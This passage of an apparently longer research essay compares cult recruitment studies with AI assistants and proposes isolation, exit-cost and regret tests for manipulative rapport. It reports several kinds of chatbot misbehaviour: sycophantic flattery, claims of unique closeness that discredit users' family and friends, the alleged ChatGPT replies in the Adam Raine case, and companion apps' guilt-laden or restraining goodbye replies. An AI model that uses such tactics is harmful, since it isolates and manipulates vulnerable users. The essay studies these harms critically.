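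The habit may still be hard to remove, because steering can have side effects and most of the successful examples involve small models or simple questions. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. To test the second idea, a developer could train one copy of a large model on warm corrections and another on the same corrections in plain language. Both copies would then reply to sad users who hold false beliefs, and those users would rate how warm the replies felt. If the first copy seemed warmer and made no more errors than the second, developers would not have to choose between warmth and accuracy.

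The developer would also have to decide how much weight to give those ratings. Users who describe a quarrel with a sister or a partner may feel most cared for when the assistant says they are entirely right, so training the assistant to maximize perceived warmth would teach it to flatter them again.

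## Weakening a person's other relationships

An assistant that tells a user she is entirely right in a quarrel with her sister may make her feel cared for, but it may also make her less likely to call her sister. Under the isolation test, rapport is manipulative if it replaces or discredits a person's other relationships, and warm if it leaves them intact or strengthens them. The woman with the lunch plan knows nobody in her new city, but she presumably has friends elsewhere. A warm reply might ask whether any of them has run a business, while a manipulative one might tell her that they never understood her ambition the way the assistant does.

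A rater can look for remarks like that in the replies, or a researcher can follow the woman for a few months and count the friends she still talks to. The results may differ, because she could lose touch with everyone because she was busy making lunches, or she could ignore many sly remarks about her friends and stay close to them.

### Ties inside and outside the group

The idea that outside relationships determine who joins a cult comes from a study of the small group around the missionary Young Oon Kim. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions that together produced a convert. The person had to feel a lasting strain, see problems in religious terms, be searching for a new faith, and have reached a turning point such as a move or a failed exam. They then had to form a bond with a member and have outside attachments that were "absent or neutralized".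 These six conditions were enough for belief, but full-time commitment also required daily contact with members.

Converts often grew attached to members while they still found the doctrine strange. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." Many of those friendships were older than the group. Kim's first American convert brought in people through relationships outside the group: two neighbors, one neighbor's husband, and the husband's coworker.

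Relationships outside the group could also keep someone from joining. A newly married student grew close to Kim and another member, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he rushed in before prayers and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He broke with it because of his marriage, while he still thought its message was probably true, and he took months to stop believing it.

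Few converts faced such a choice. Some, whom Lofland and Stark called "social atoms", had just moved and knew almost nobody. Most had acquaintances, but none close enough to notice a conversion in progress or feel entitled to object. A German immigrant loved his mother but did not tell her until months after he had made up his mind, and she disowned him. A soldier in Oklahoma wrote home about his new faith, and his mother called him a fanatic. He was hurt, but the doctrine let him count her objection in its favor, and he decided that he now understood a little of the rejection his Master had suffered.

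"Absent or neutralized" therefore covers two very different situations. In the first, a group attracts people who were already lonely, so it did not cause their loneliness. Most of the converts in the 1965 account seem to fit this description, although two women had left their husbands and children for the group. In the second, a belief discredits whoever questions it, as in the soldier's case. This is much closer to what the isolation test is meant to detect.

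The evidence for the model is also thin. Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of 21 converts, all from one group. Greil and Rudy's *What Have We Learned from Process Models* compared ten case studies of conversion and singled out bonds with members and intensive contact, but not weak outside ties, as the general parts of the model.

The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued in 1980 that ordinary Mormon church members, more than missionaries, bring in converts by befriending people outside the faith. The blog post *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014) recounts their finding, along with instructions that told Mormons to play down religion while making these friends and to mention their church later. It also cites 1980 work by David Snow and colleagues, which found that successful movements recruit mainly through networks of friends and family. A church that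 grows this way needs its members to keep their outside friends, so it can pass the isolation test even if its advice to delay mentioning religion raises doubts under the tests of concealment and purpose.

Other groups fail the isolation test openly. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Affective Commitment*, the Hare Krishna movement expected converts to give up the company of non-devotees, and converts named the devotees' warmth as a major attraction. Balch describes a group whose two leaders, Bo and Peep, promised a journey to heaven by UFO to followers who first gave up their friends, family, jobs and possessions. Neither group needed to hide this demand, so an observer could have found it without judging whether anyone's affection was sincere. But a Catholic who enters an enclosed convent also gives up most outside company, usually knowing this in advance. A rule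 that separates people from their families is stronger evidence of manipulation when they learn of it only after they have made friends inside.

### Galanter's 104 workshop guests

In a study published in 1980, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests at the Unification Church's American workshops. He measured how far they accepted the church's beliefs and how close they were to its members and to people outside it. About 30 guests stayed beyond the first weekend, and about nine joined the church.

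The late dropouts, who stayed past the weekend but eventually went home, were similar to those who joined in how far they accepted the church's beliefs and how close they felt to its members. But those who joined had weaker ties to people outside the church.

If Galanter was right, a guest could have better judged whether she was about to join by asking herself whom she would miss at home than by asking how warm the hosts made her feel, because late dropouts felt the warmth too. Galanti's weekend fits this pattern. She left Camp K fond of Jane and no longer thinking about the church's faults, and then a friend picked her up and reminded her of them.

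The sample is too small to support much more than that. With about nine people in one group and 20 in the other, a comparison would miss a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large, about half the time. So joiners may have believed more, or felt closer to the members, without Galanter detecting it. The difference in outside ties is more secure because he did detect it, but differences found in small studies tend to be exaggerated.

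The result also does not establish that the church weakened anyone's ties. Joiners may have arrived with fewer friends, in which case weak ties indicate who is vulnerable to recruitment, whatever the recruiters do. Guests who had already decided to join may also have begun to describe their old friends as less important. Galanter did see hosts control whom guests spent time with and what they discussed during a workshop. Hosts discouraged conversation that strayed from the theme and placed enough members in each small group to control it. Those practices limit a guest's chance to hear a second opinion, and an observer can record them without knowing how many friends the guest has at home.

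### Trials of loneliness and time with other people

With AI assistants, researchers can measure people's relationships before and after use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

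The trial measured loneliness separately from time spent with friends and family. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less, as one would expect if the chatbot had relieved loneliness while replacing some human company. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

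People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier and socializing less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have used ChatGPT more because of it. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to an assistant all evening.

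The comparison between voices is more informative about warmth. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialized significantly less than heavy users of text, but Fang and colleagues report no such difference for the engaging voice. If an expressive manner drew people away from their friends, heavy users of the engaging voice should have socialized the least.

A later trial varied how much the assistant agreed with people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, which the researchers chose so that the user might be making a mistake. The table compares the sycophantic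 version with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Result with the sycophantic version | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from close friends and family over the AI | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51, compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
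| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |

People who used the sycophantic version saw their friends as much as the others did but enjoyed it slightly less. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of this to how well participants felt understood by the people in their lives compared with the AI. Participants who used the neutral version rated the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the AI. With the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this difference statistically accounted for 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction.

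These results suggest a mild form of replacement and little sign that the flattery discredited anyone. In an experiment with 1,099 people, users blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a sycophantic AI than after a neutral one. In another, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic version were more likely to feel they had discussed the problem enough, and they expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. Nobody measured whether those later conversations were harder, so the title's claim about effort is based on what people expected.

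The trial also leaves open whether the drop in satisfaction came from the assistant's unearned agreement or from its warmth. All versions had the same instructions about tone, but the researchers removed validating language from the neutral version's replies in a second step. They did not test an assistant that comforted people and still told them when they were wrong. If people using such an assistant remained as satisfied with their friends as people using the neutral one, the agreement would be the cause of the drop.

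### Chat logs from people who developed delusions

Three weeks of assigned conversations may be too mild to show what happens in the worst cases. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The researchers used another language model to label the 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o.

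One label comes close to the isolation test. It marks messages in which the chatbot claims a special connection with the user by contrasting itself with other people, as in "Even if no one else listens, I will keep speaking that truth". Intense affection alone does not count. On average, 7.7 percent of the chatbot's messages to a participant received this label, and 17 of the 19 participants received at least five. In a small check, human raters agreed with only seven of the 11 messages that the model labeled this way, so the true rate may be nearer 5 percent. At that rate, someone who exchanged a hundred messages in an evening would read two or three such claims.

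Sixteen of the 19 participants also wrote at least five messages saying they felt alone or misunderstood. Some of the chatbot's claims may have been clumsy attempts to comfort them. Moore and colleagues had no logs from unharmed users, so they could not tell whether such claims are unusually common before a delusion develops.

Many of the logs include a pattern that online commentators named "spiralism" in 2025. Users and chatbots write to each other about spirals, recursion and a consciousness awakening inside the machine, and some users share the results or pass on prompts meant to awaken other chatbots. Moore and colleagues applied a label for mystical themes to an average of 41.7 percent of the chatbot's messages, but the label also covers astrology, souls and telepathy, so that figure is an upper limit on spiralism. Several participants invented rituals to preserve "their" chatbot from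 one conversation to the next. One pasted the same incantation into many conversations, and the chatbot said that this had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

The isolation test depends on how the chatbot treats doubters. Mystical beliefs do not by themselves cut anyone off, and people who share them can become friends. One participant brought the chatbot evidence against the AI being sentient, including articles and the opinions of people they knew. The chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress. The soldier in Oklahoma had explained away his mother's letter in much the same way, although he had a group and a doctrine to help him.

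Some newer models make fewer claims of closeness in the same situations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) replayed excerpts from 18 of these users' logs and had other models write the next reply. The original chatbots had expressed romance, friendship or a unique connection in 67 percent of the replies scored for these behaviors. The rate was 11 percent for GPT-5.4, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 53 percent for a version of Grok 4.20. Adding 100 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate by about six percentage points, so short tests may make a model look safer than it is.

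The comparison with 67 percent makes the newer models look better than they should, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o scored only 36 percent when they ran it again. The category is also too broad for the isolation test, since a reply that calls the user a good writing partner can count as friendship. In the earlier check of the labels, the model and the human raters agreed on the friendship label hardly more often than chance. A developer who wanted to reduce isolation would do better to count only the replies that present the assistant as a rival to other people, because eliminating the whole category could just make the assistant colder.

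Reports from families suggest that isolation is common in severe cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts sent to a support group, about half from users and half from relatives, partners or friends. Isolation appeared in 31 percent of users' accounts and 84 percent of the others, and relationship breakdown in 19 and 48 percent. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, which probably explains some of the gap. Users may also not notice or not mind that they are withdrawing.

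People sent in these accounts because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the percentages do not apply to users in general. It is also unclear whether the isolation or the chatbot use came first. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, which suggests that some of these people were already isolated. The accounts written by others also leave out users who had nobody left to write one.

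### What lawsuits allege

Some families have gone to court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that after Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the side of Adam that Adam let him see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. The complaint also alleges that when Adam wanted to leave a sign in view that might lead someone to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 filing and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

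*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) lists this case among others from court filings, news stories and medical reports. In another, a mother reported that a chatbot had told her son during a delusional breakdown that his parents were dangerous and that he should stop taking his prescribed medication. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, with allegations including dependency, delusions and suicide.

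Plaintiffs quote the lines that help them most, so a complaint is poor evidence of how often assistants talk this way. But a complete chat log can confirm or refute a quotation, and no comparable record exists of what a cult recruiter said in 1979. If ChatGPT gave the alleged reply about Adam's brother, the reply fails the isolation test even though part of it may be true, since most teenagers do hide things from their brothers. A friend who knew that would have encouraged Adam to tell his brother more, whereas the alleged reply presented the brother's ignorance as a reason to rely on ChatGPT.

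### Users with nobody else, or with an abusive family

The isolation test is hardest to apply to someone who has no relationships to weaken. One of Lofland and Stark's social atoms could spend every evening with an assistant without losing a friend, so a count of friends before and after would show no harm. For such a user, the assistant may be better than silence. A rater can still check whether the assistant helps the person meet anyone. Ending every reply with "have you talked to a friend about this?" reminds a lonely person of the problem without helping. A suggestion has to fit the person's life, such as contacting a former colleague they mentioned last week.

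In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, the strength of people's social networks made no significant difference to the effects on the main outcomes, including whom they preferred to ask for advice. Isolated users might have been expected to be the most easily influenced, as Galanter's joiners seem to have been. The trial could still have missed such a difference, because the main outcomes did not include satisfaction with social life, and the sample may have had too few people with almost no contacts to show a separate effect.

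A good adviser may want to weaken a user's relationship with a violent partner or an abusive parent. Counting every criticism of a relative as manipulation would penalize an assistant for telling a woman that her husband has no right to lock her in the house. It would also encourage developers to build assistants that send people back to those who hurt them. But an assistant hears only one side, and a frightened or delusional user may sincerely describe loving parents as a threat. The mother's report about her son illustrates this risk.

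Researchers could examine this by changing the facts of a conflict while keeping the user's feelings the same. Suppose a user writes that she is furious with her father and is thinking of cutting him off. In one version he forgot her birthday, in another he reads her private messages, and in a third he hits her. The advice should become more protective of her as his conduct gets worse. An assistant that encourages her to cut him off in all three is responding to her anger. Urging reconciliation in all three is no safer, because that advice also ignores what he did.

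The test should also record whom the assistant suggests in the father's place. Someone helping a woman leave a violent home would ask about a sister, a neighbor or a shelter, so that she ends up with more people to rely on. An assistant that tells her to trust nobody else has isolated her, even if it was right about her father. The test should record the same thing for the woman with the lunch plan, although she has no one to escape from. The warm, accurate reply suggested that she try one office for a month, which would at least let her meet the people who eat there.

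## The cost of leaving

Someone who can call a sister or a neighbor also finds it easier to leave a relationship that has gone bad. Exit costs are what a person would lose or suffer, emotionally or otherwise, by leaving a group or relationship. Under the exit-cost test, rapport is manipulative if it makes leaving hard. Suppose the woman with the lunch plan has talked to her assistant every evening for three months and now wants to try another. She might lose the recipes and supplier lists in her old conversations, and she might miss the assistant's jokes. The assistant might also tell her that it will be lonely without her. Any of these could make her hesitate, but missing the jokes is not a sign that anyone has manipulated her.

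### A price for leaving

Benjamin Zablocki, who complained that other sociologists had blacklisted the idea of brainwashing, built his own version of it around exit costs. His theory concerns what a group does to people who have already converted. Zablocki (2005) defines a member's exit cost as what it would take to get her to leave. If she would leave for $10,000 one year but asks for $100,000 the next, her exit cost has risen. The theory predicts that a member's exit cost will be higher after the group's program of persuasion than before it.

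The theory fits his denial that brainwashing overthrows free will. A member can still choose to leave, even if leaving has become ten times harder for her.

Dick Anthony, Robbins's co-author, attacked the theory in a 103-page chapter. He argued that every theory of brainwashing has to separate involuntary from voluntary conduct, and that Zablocki had brought involuntariness back in through "tactical ambiguity". In his reading of the theory, a brainwashed member resembles an addict who wants to stop and can't. He also objected that an outside observer could not tell whether exit costs had risen, which would make the theory unfalsifiable. He wrote that Zablocki should at least show that people leave the most controlling groups less often than other groups, and preferably also show that members wanted to leave while they were still inside.

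Zablocki divided the chapter into 98 propositions and judged that none was a relevant and correct challenge to his theory. About a third concerned free will. He replied that he had never used the words "voluntary" or "involuntary" in his writing on the subject, and he agreed with Anthony that nobody can test whether a group has overthrown someone's free will. He added that falsifiability applies to hypotheses, not concepts. A researcher can find out how large a bribe a member would take to leave. Emotional costs are harder to express in dollars, but psychologists already use questionnaires to measure self-esteem and racial prejudice.

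Zablocki has the stronger position on measurement, because the prediction that E₂ exceeds E₁ is falsifiable. But money is an awkward unit. A member who has renounced possessions may refuse any sum, while one who has given away her savings may accept less than before because she needs the money.

A more serious problem is that a rising price doesn't show manipulation. Most people would ask for more to leave a happy marriage after five years than after five weeks. Suppose the member's price rose by $90,000. She has made friends and found work she loves, which accounts for $50,000. She has also sold her apartment and left her job, so life outside looks worse, which adds $25,000. The last $15,000 reflects a new rule that members must shun anyone who leaves. Zablocki's measure adds these together, but only the shunning is clearly a penalty. The $25,000 counts against the group if its leaders pressed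 her to give up her apartment and job, and much less if she did so on her own initiative.

### Members who left and members born inside

Many people did leave, including about half of Barker's London converts within two years and most of those who ever joined The Family. Kidnapping cannot explain most of those departures. People who left within months evidently found leaving bearable.

Zablocki answered that turnover is the wrong measure, because a group can lose most of its recruits and still keep a stable, highly committed core. He was right to insist on measuring individuals. Suppose a group has ten members, five of whom would leave if paid $10,000 and five if paid $100,000, so that the average price is $55,000. If the first five leave, the average rises to $100,000 although nobody's price has changed. A researcher who compared new members with veterans would mistake this difference for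 the effect of something the group did to its members. Researchers studying companion apps could make the same error, because people who still use an app after a year are probably those who liked it most from the start.

Still, if most recruits leave, a defender of the theory can't claim that the group traps recruits in general, only that it may make leaving very hard for a minority.

People born into a group can have a lot to lose by leaving, even though no one recruited them. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) summarizes Nicole Shoenberger and Chris Grayburn's interviews with former members who grew up in new religious movements. Leaving usually meant breaking with their parents, and many put it off for that reason. Many also thought they had struggled more to find jobs, date and go to college. Most kept a religious faith of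 some kind, and few used exit counselors.

Leaving was harder for people raised in the group than for recruits, who could often go home to the families they had left. But we can infer little from that difficulty about whether the affection in their childhood homes was manipulative. The group adds a penalty if its leaders order parents to cut off a child who leaves, but a child whose heartbroken parents keep calling also suffers a loss, even though nobody planned it.

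### Goodbyes on companion apps

A companion app can make saying goodbye unpleasant, though it can't shun anyone. The company gains if the user stays, and a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11 and 20 percent of users say goodbye before they log off, and on some apps more than half do so after long conversations.

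Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues report in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) that over a third of replies to goodbyes on leading apps used an emotionally manipulative tactic. The team held short conversations on six apps, sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and collected 200 replies from each app. The share that used at least one tactic was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, produced none. The average is 37.4 percent without Flourish and 31 percent with it.

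The researchers found six tactics and tested five of them on 1,161 people. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye when prompted, and received either a plain farewell or a reply using one of the five tactics. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and the reply to it, then rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

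| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
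| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used several tactics. The most common tactic is also the mildest, since plenty of good hosts say "You're leaving already?" at the door. Counting every such remark as manipulation makes the apps look somewhat worse than they are, but telling users they can't go is much harder to excuse.

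All five tactics kept people talking longer. Press reports said that they increased the number of messages as much as 14 times, and the averages in the table imply nearly 16 times for the fear-of-missing-out tactic. But the baseline was about one message for every four people, and the tactics added less than a minute and a half. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too".

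People who received the fear-of-missing-out reply were more curious than those who received a plain farewell, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. Pleas and restraint made people angry, and some stayed just long enough to object. People did not stay for enjoyment, and guilt did not explain any of the effects.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It seems to need very little rapport and to work more like a television cliffhanger. The reply closest to an emotional penalty for leaving, "I exist solely for you", was the least effective at keeping people. That could change after months of conversation, since people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they have just met.

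De Freitas told Karpas in an interview (*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, 2026) that people are not very good at noticing manipulation through fear of missing out. They did rate a reply that used it as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but the reply did not make them want to quit the app. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore keep this tactic, the most effective one. Noticing the intent does seem to help, since De Freitas reports that it weakened the effect of curiosity. The warning labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested were much less effective against flattery.

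These replies are unusually easy to identify. Two people who classified them independently agreed almost perfectly on every app. But the researchers don't know whether the replies came from training, from the companies' instructions or from neither. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive character may be popular because some users enjoy the drama.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

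In August 2025 OpenAI ended many of these relationships itself. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, and most users lost access. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

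When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it acknowledged that some users preferred the model's warmth and said that newer models let people adjust the tone. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be half a million people if ChatGPT had 500 million users. That percentage does not measure how much each of them would lose. Fortune reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that users were again in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold.

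Many of the August protesters wrote as if someone had died. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6 percent did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Comments in Japanese were similar. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a user who had cried all morning over the loss of a "friend of my heart".

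Lai thinks such users protested because they had nowhere to go. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some people tried to recreate their companions on other services. Someone who believes that Rui exists only in GPT-4o can't do that, so they can only demand the model back.

Users also objected to having no say. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, about half demanded rights or a fair process, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Those 31 posts were no more likely to express grief. Users therefore seem to have had two complaints, one about losing GPT-4o and another about how OpenAI took it away. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026, likewise found users arguing about whether the replacement was adequate and whether the decision was reasonable.

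Neither collection shows how a typical user felt, since people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post under the hashtag. The posts in Lai's collection came from only 381 accounts.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o also fits badly with the idea that it was trying to hold on to its users, because a company that wanted only to exploit their attachment would have kept the model running and charged more for it. A product can become hard to leave without any plan to trap people, and this made it harder for OpenAI to move users when it wanted to.

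### Grief, attachment and addiction

Similar reactions followed changes to other products. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company altered or ended an AI companion. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately afterwards on related Reddit forums. The rise tended to be larger when users lost the features that sustained the relationship and, for several outcomes, when the company gave little help with the transition.

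These results probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Do and colleagues counted an event only if users had lost access to the companion altogether or the event had provoked a documented negative reaction, so the sample excluded changes that nobody minded. They also measured what users expressed across whole forums, and upset users may have posted more than the rest.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, about half of which used qualitative methods such as interviews and open surveys. Users described crying, insomnia and a sense that developers had murdered their companion. Most of the evidence was users' own descriptions rather than clinical diagnoses, and the studies could not establish that the change to the companion had caused the distress. Some users later spent more time with other people.

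The words "attachment" and "addiction" suggest something stronger than missing a companion. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, of 12 studies. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close, turns to them for comfort, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Addiction requires a loss of control, a habit that crowds out other parts of life, or continued use despite serious harm. The reviewers found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies did not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct addiction.

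That leaves both possible. The reviewers covered work only up to 2025 and had lost the records of their first search, so the 12 studies are not a complete set. De Freitas takes the other side in a May 2026 working paper listed by the HBS AI Institute. The paper's title calls AI companions "hyper attachment and caregiving targets". The GPT-4o posts offer some evidence of comfort and of distress at separation, but little about whether the model helped anyone explore the world.

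The exit-cost test doesn't depend on who is right, because people can suffer a real loss without meeting the definition of attachment or addiction.

### Costs that a product adds

Pain at losing something valuable is normal, and a company can prevent it only by making a product that nobody would miss. The difficulties in leaving that count as evidence of manipulation are those the company could remove without taking away anything the user values. The table applies this rule to the woman who wants to change assistants.

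| What makes her hesitate | Could the company remove it? |
|---|---|
| She would miss its sense of humor | No |
| A new assistant would not know her suppliers | Partly, by letting her export her conversations |
| It says it will be lonely without her | Yes |
| She would lose features that she unlocked by returning every day | Yes |
| A message tries to make her feel guilty when she deletes her account | Yes |

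Some products do make leaving harder. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companions that seem to need daily visits and unlock new abilities for frequent users, which can make people feel obliged to look after them. According to research reported by Neuroscience News, account-deletion messages use guilt to keep people dependent. Lock-in can also be less emotional. Wu cites an argument that people who can't take their data elsewhere lose bargaining power when a service changes.

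A sudden shutdown combines both kinds of cost. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress may be both an expected response to losing a source of support and a consumer protection issue. The company may be unable to prevent the loss, but it can warn users. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which advance notice reduced feelings of loss, especially among the most attached users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes that companies design a clear ending and use it to direct people toward human relationships, which no major platform had done when the paper appeared.

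The rule works less well for flattery. If the woman has come to rely on hearing that she is a born founder, an honest assistant would have to stop saying it, and she would miss the praise. But she would also miss a warm, accurate assistant, so she can't tell which kind she had by how much she misses it.

A developer could at least measure how much pleas to stay add to the cost of leaving. It could randomly give new users either plain farewells or emotional ones, and ask everyone in the first week and again after three months how much they would have to be paid to give up the assistant for a month. If the average answer rose from $5 to $20 with plain farewells and from $5 to $35 with emotional ones, the pleas would have added $15. The other $15 of the increase might reflect good advice and good company, or three months of undeserved praise, and the developer would have to read the conversations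 to find out.

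## What people report, and what they later regret

The developer could also ask people what they think of the assistant after they stop using it. Under the regret test, rapport was manipulative if a fully informed user would reject the way it influenced them. The woman with the lunch plan might be angry to learn that her assistant called most plans brilliant, or she might say she had needed the encouragement and would want it again.

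But people change their minds. David Molko knew who had recruited him by the time he joined the Unification Church, yet he sued it for fraud after deprogrammers seized him. Scholars of new religious movements found many such reversals. Current members generally said they had joined freely, while some former members said the group had brainwashed them.

### Linda Epstein's two statements

From about 1971, worried parents in North America turned to a deprogrammer named Ted Patrick. Kent and Swanson (2017), in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, write that after a successful deprogramming he had the young person sign a statement denouncing the group and, if possible, repeat the denunciation at a press conference.

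In March 1975, the father of Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna devotee, led her into a Toronto hotel room so that Patrick and his associates could deprogram her. Three nights later she signed a prepared statement, which said she would have killed her parents if the movement's leaders had ordered it. It also asked the authorities to remove her if she ever went back, "regardless of what I may say or do at the time". She rejoined in December, swore an affidavit that she had done so by choice, and said she had signed the statement under duress.

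Epstein had disowned the affidavit in advance, so anyone who believed her denunciation had to ignore the affidavit. Devotees could equally dismiss the denunciation as the work of her captors. She made the denunciation after three nights with people who wanted her out of the movement, and the affidavit after returning to people who wanted her to stay. Neither is good evidence of what she would have thought if given the facts and left alone.

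Such removals were common enough to affect research. The sociologist David Bromley counted 397 coercive deprogrammings of Unification Church members between January 1973 and July 1986. The psychologist Michael Langone surveyed parents who had attempted a deprogramming and found that 37 percent of the children had gone back to their groups.

### Who says "brainwashed"

Early impressions of former members came largely from people who had gone through deprogramming. Margaret Singer acknowledged that most of the former members she treated had done so. Conway, Siegelman and Coggins surveyed 426 former members, and 70 percent had gone through deprogramming. In Langone's survey of 301 people, 13 percent had.

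The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 former members of the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement and the Children of God, all of whom had left voluntarily. He found them partly through posters and newspaper advertisements. When he asked them to choose the word or phrase that best described how they felt about their time in the group, two-thirds chose "wiser for the experience", 9 percent chose "duped/brainwashed" and 7 percent chose "angry".

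Wright concluded that 91 percent of the former members he interviewed felt they had taken part entirely voluntarily. That figure seems to include everyone who did not choose "duped/brainwashed", which is too generous, since someone who chose "wiser" could also have felt deceived. Wright noted that a few who chose "wiser" saw joining as a mistake from which they had salvaged something. Still, few of his interviewees who left by themselves described their experience as brainwashing.

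Trudy Solomon, who surveyed former Unification Church members, attributed the difference to the people they associated with after leaving. She argued that the anti-cult movement gave them a new set of attitudes, whether they had sought it out or their parents had imposed it on them. James Lewis, who surveyed 154 former members of several controversial groups for *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (1986), also found that the more contact people had had with the anti-cult movement, the more their views of their old group matched the hostile stereotype.

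This correlation has other possible explanations. People with happy memories of a group have little reason to contact its opponents. Those who do make contact may learn something true, for instance that recruiters had used the same lines on everyone. The first explanation applies less to people who were deprogrammed, because they had not chosen the contact. But their parents had chosen it for them, perhaps because the group was unusually harsh.

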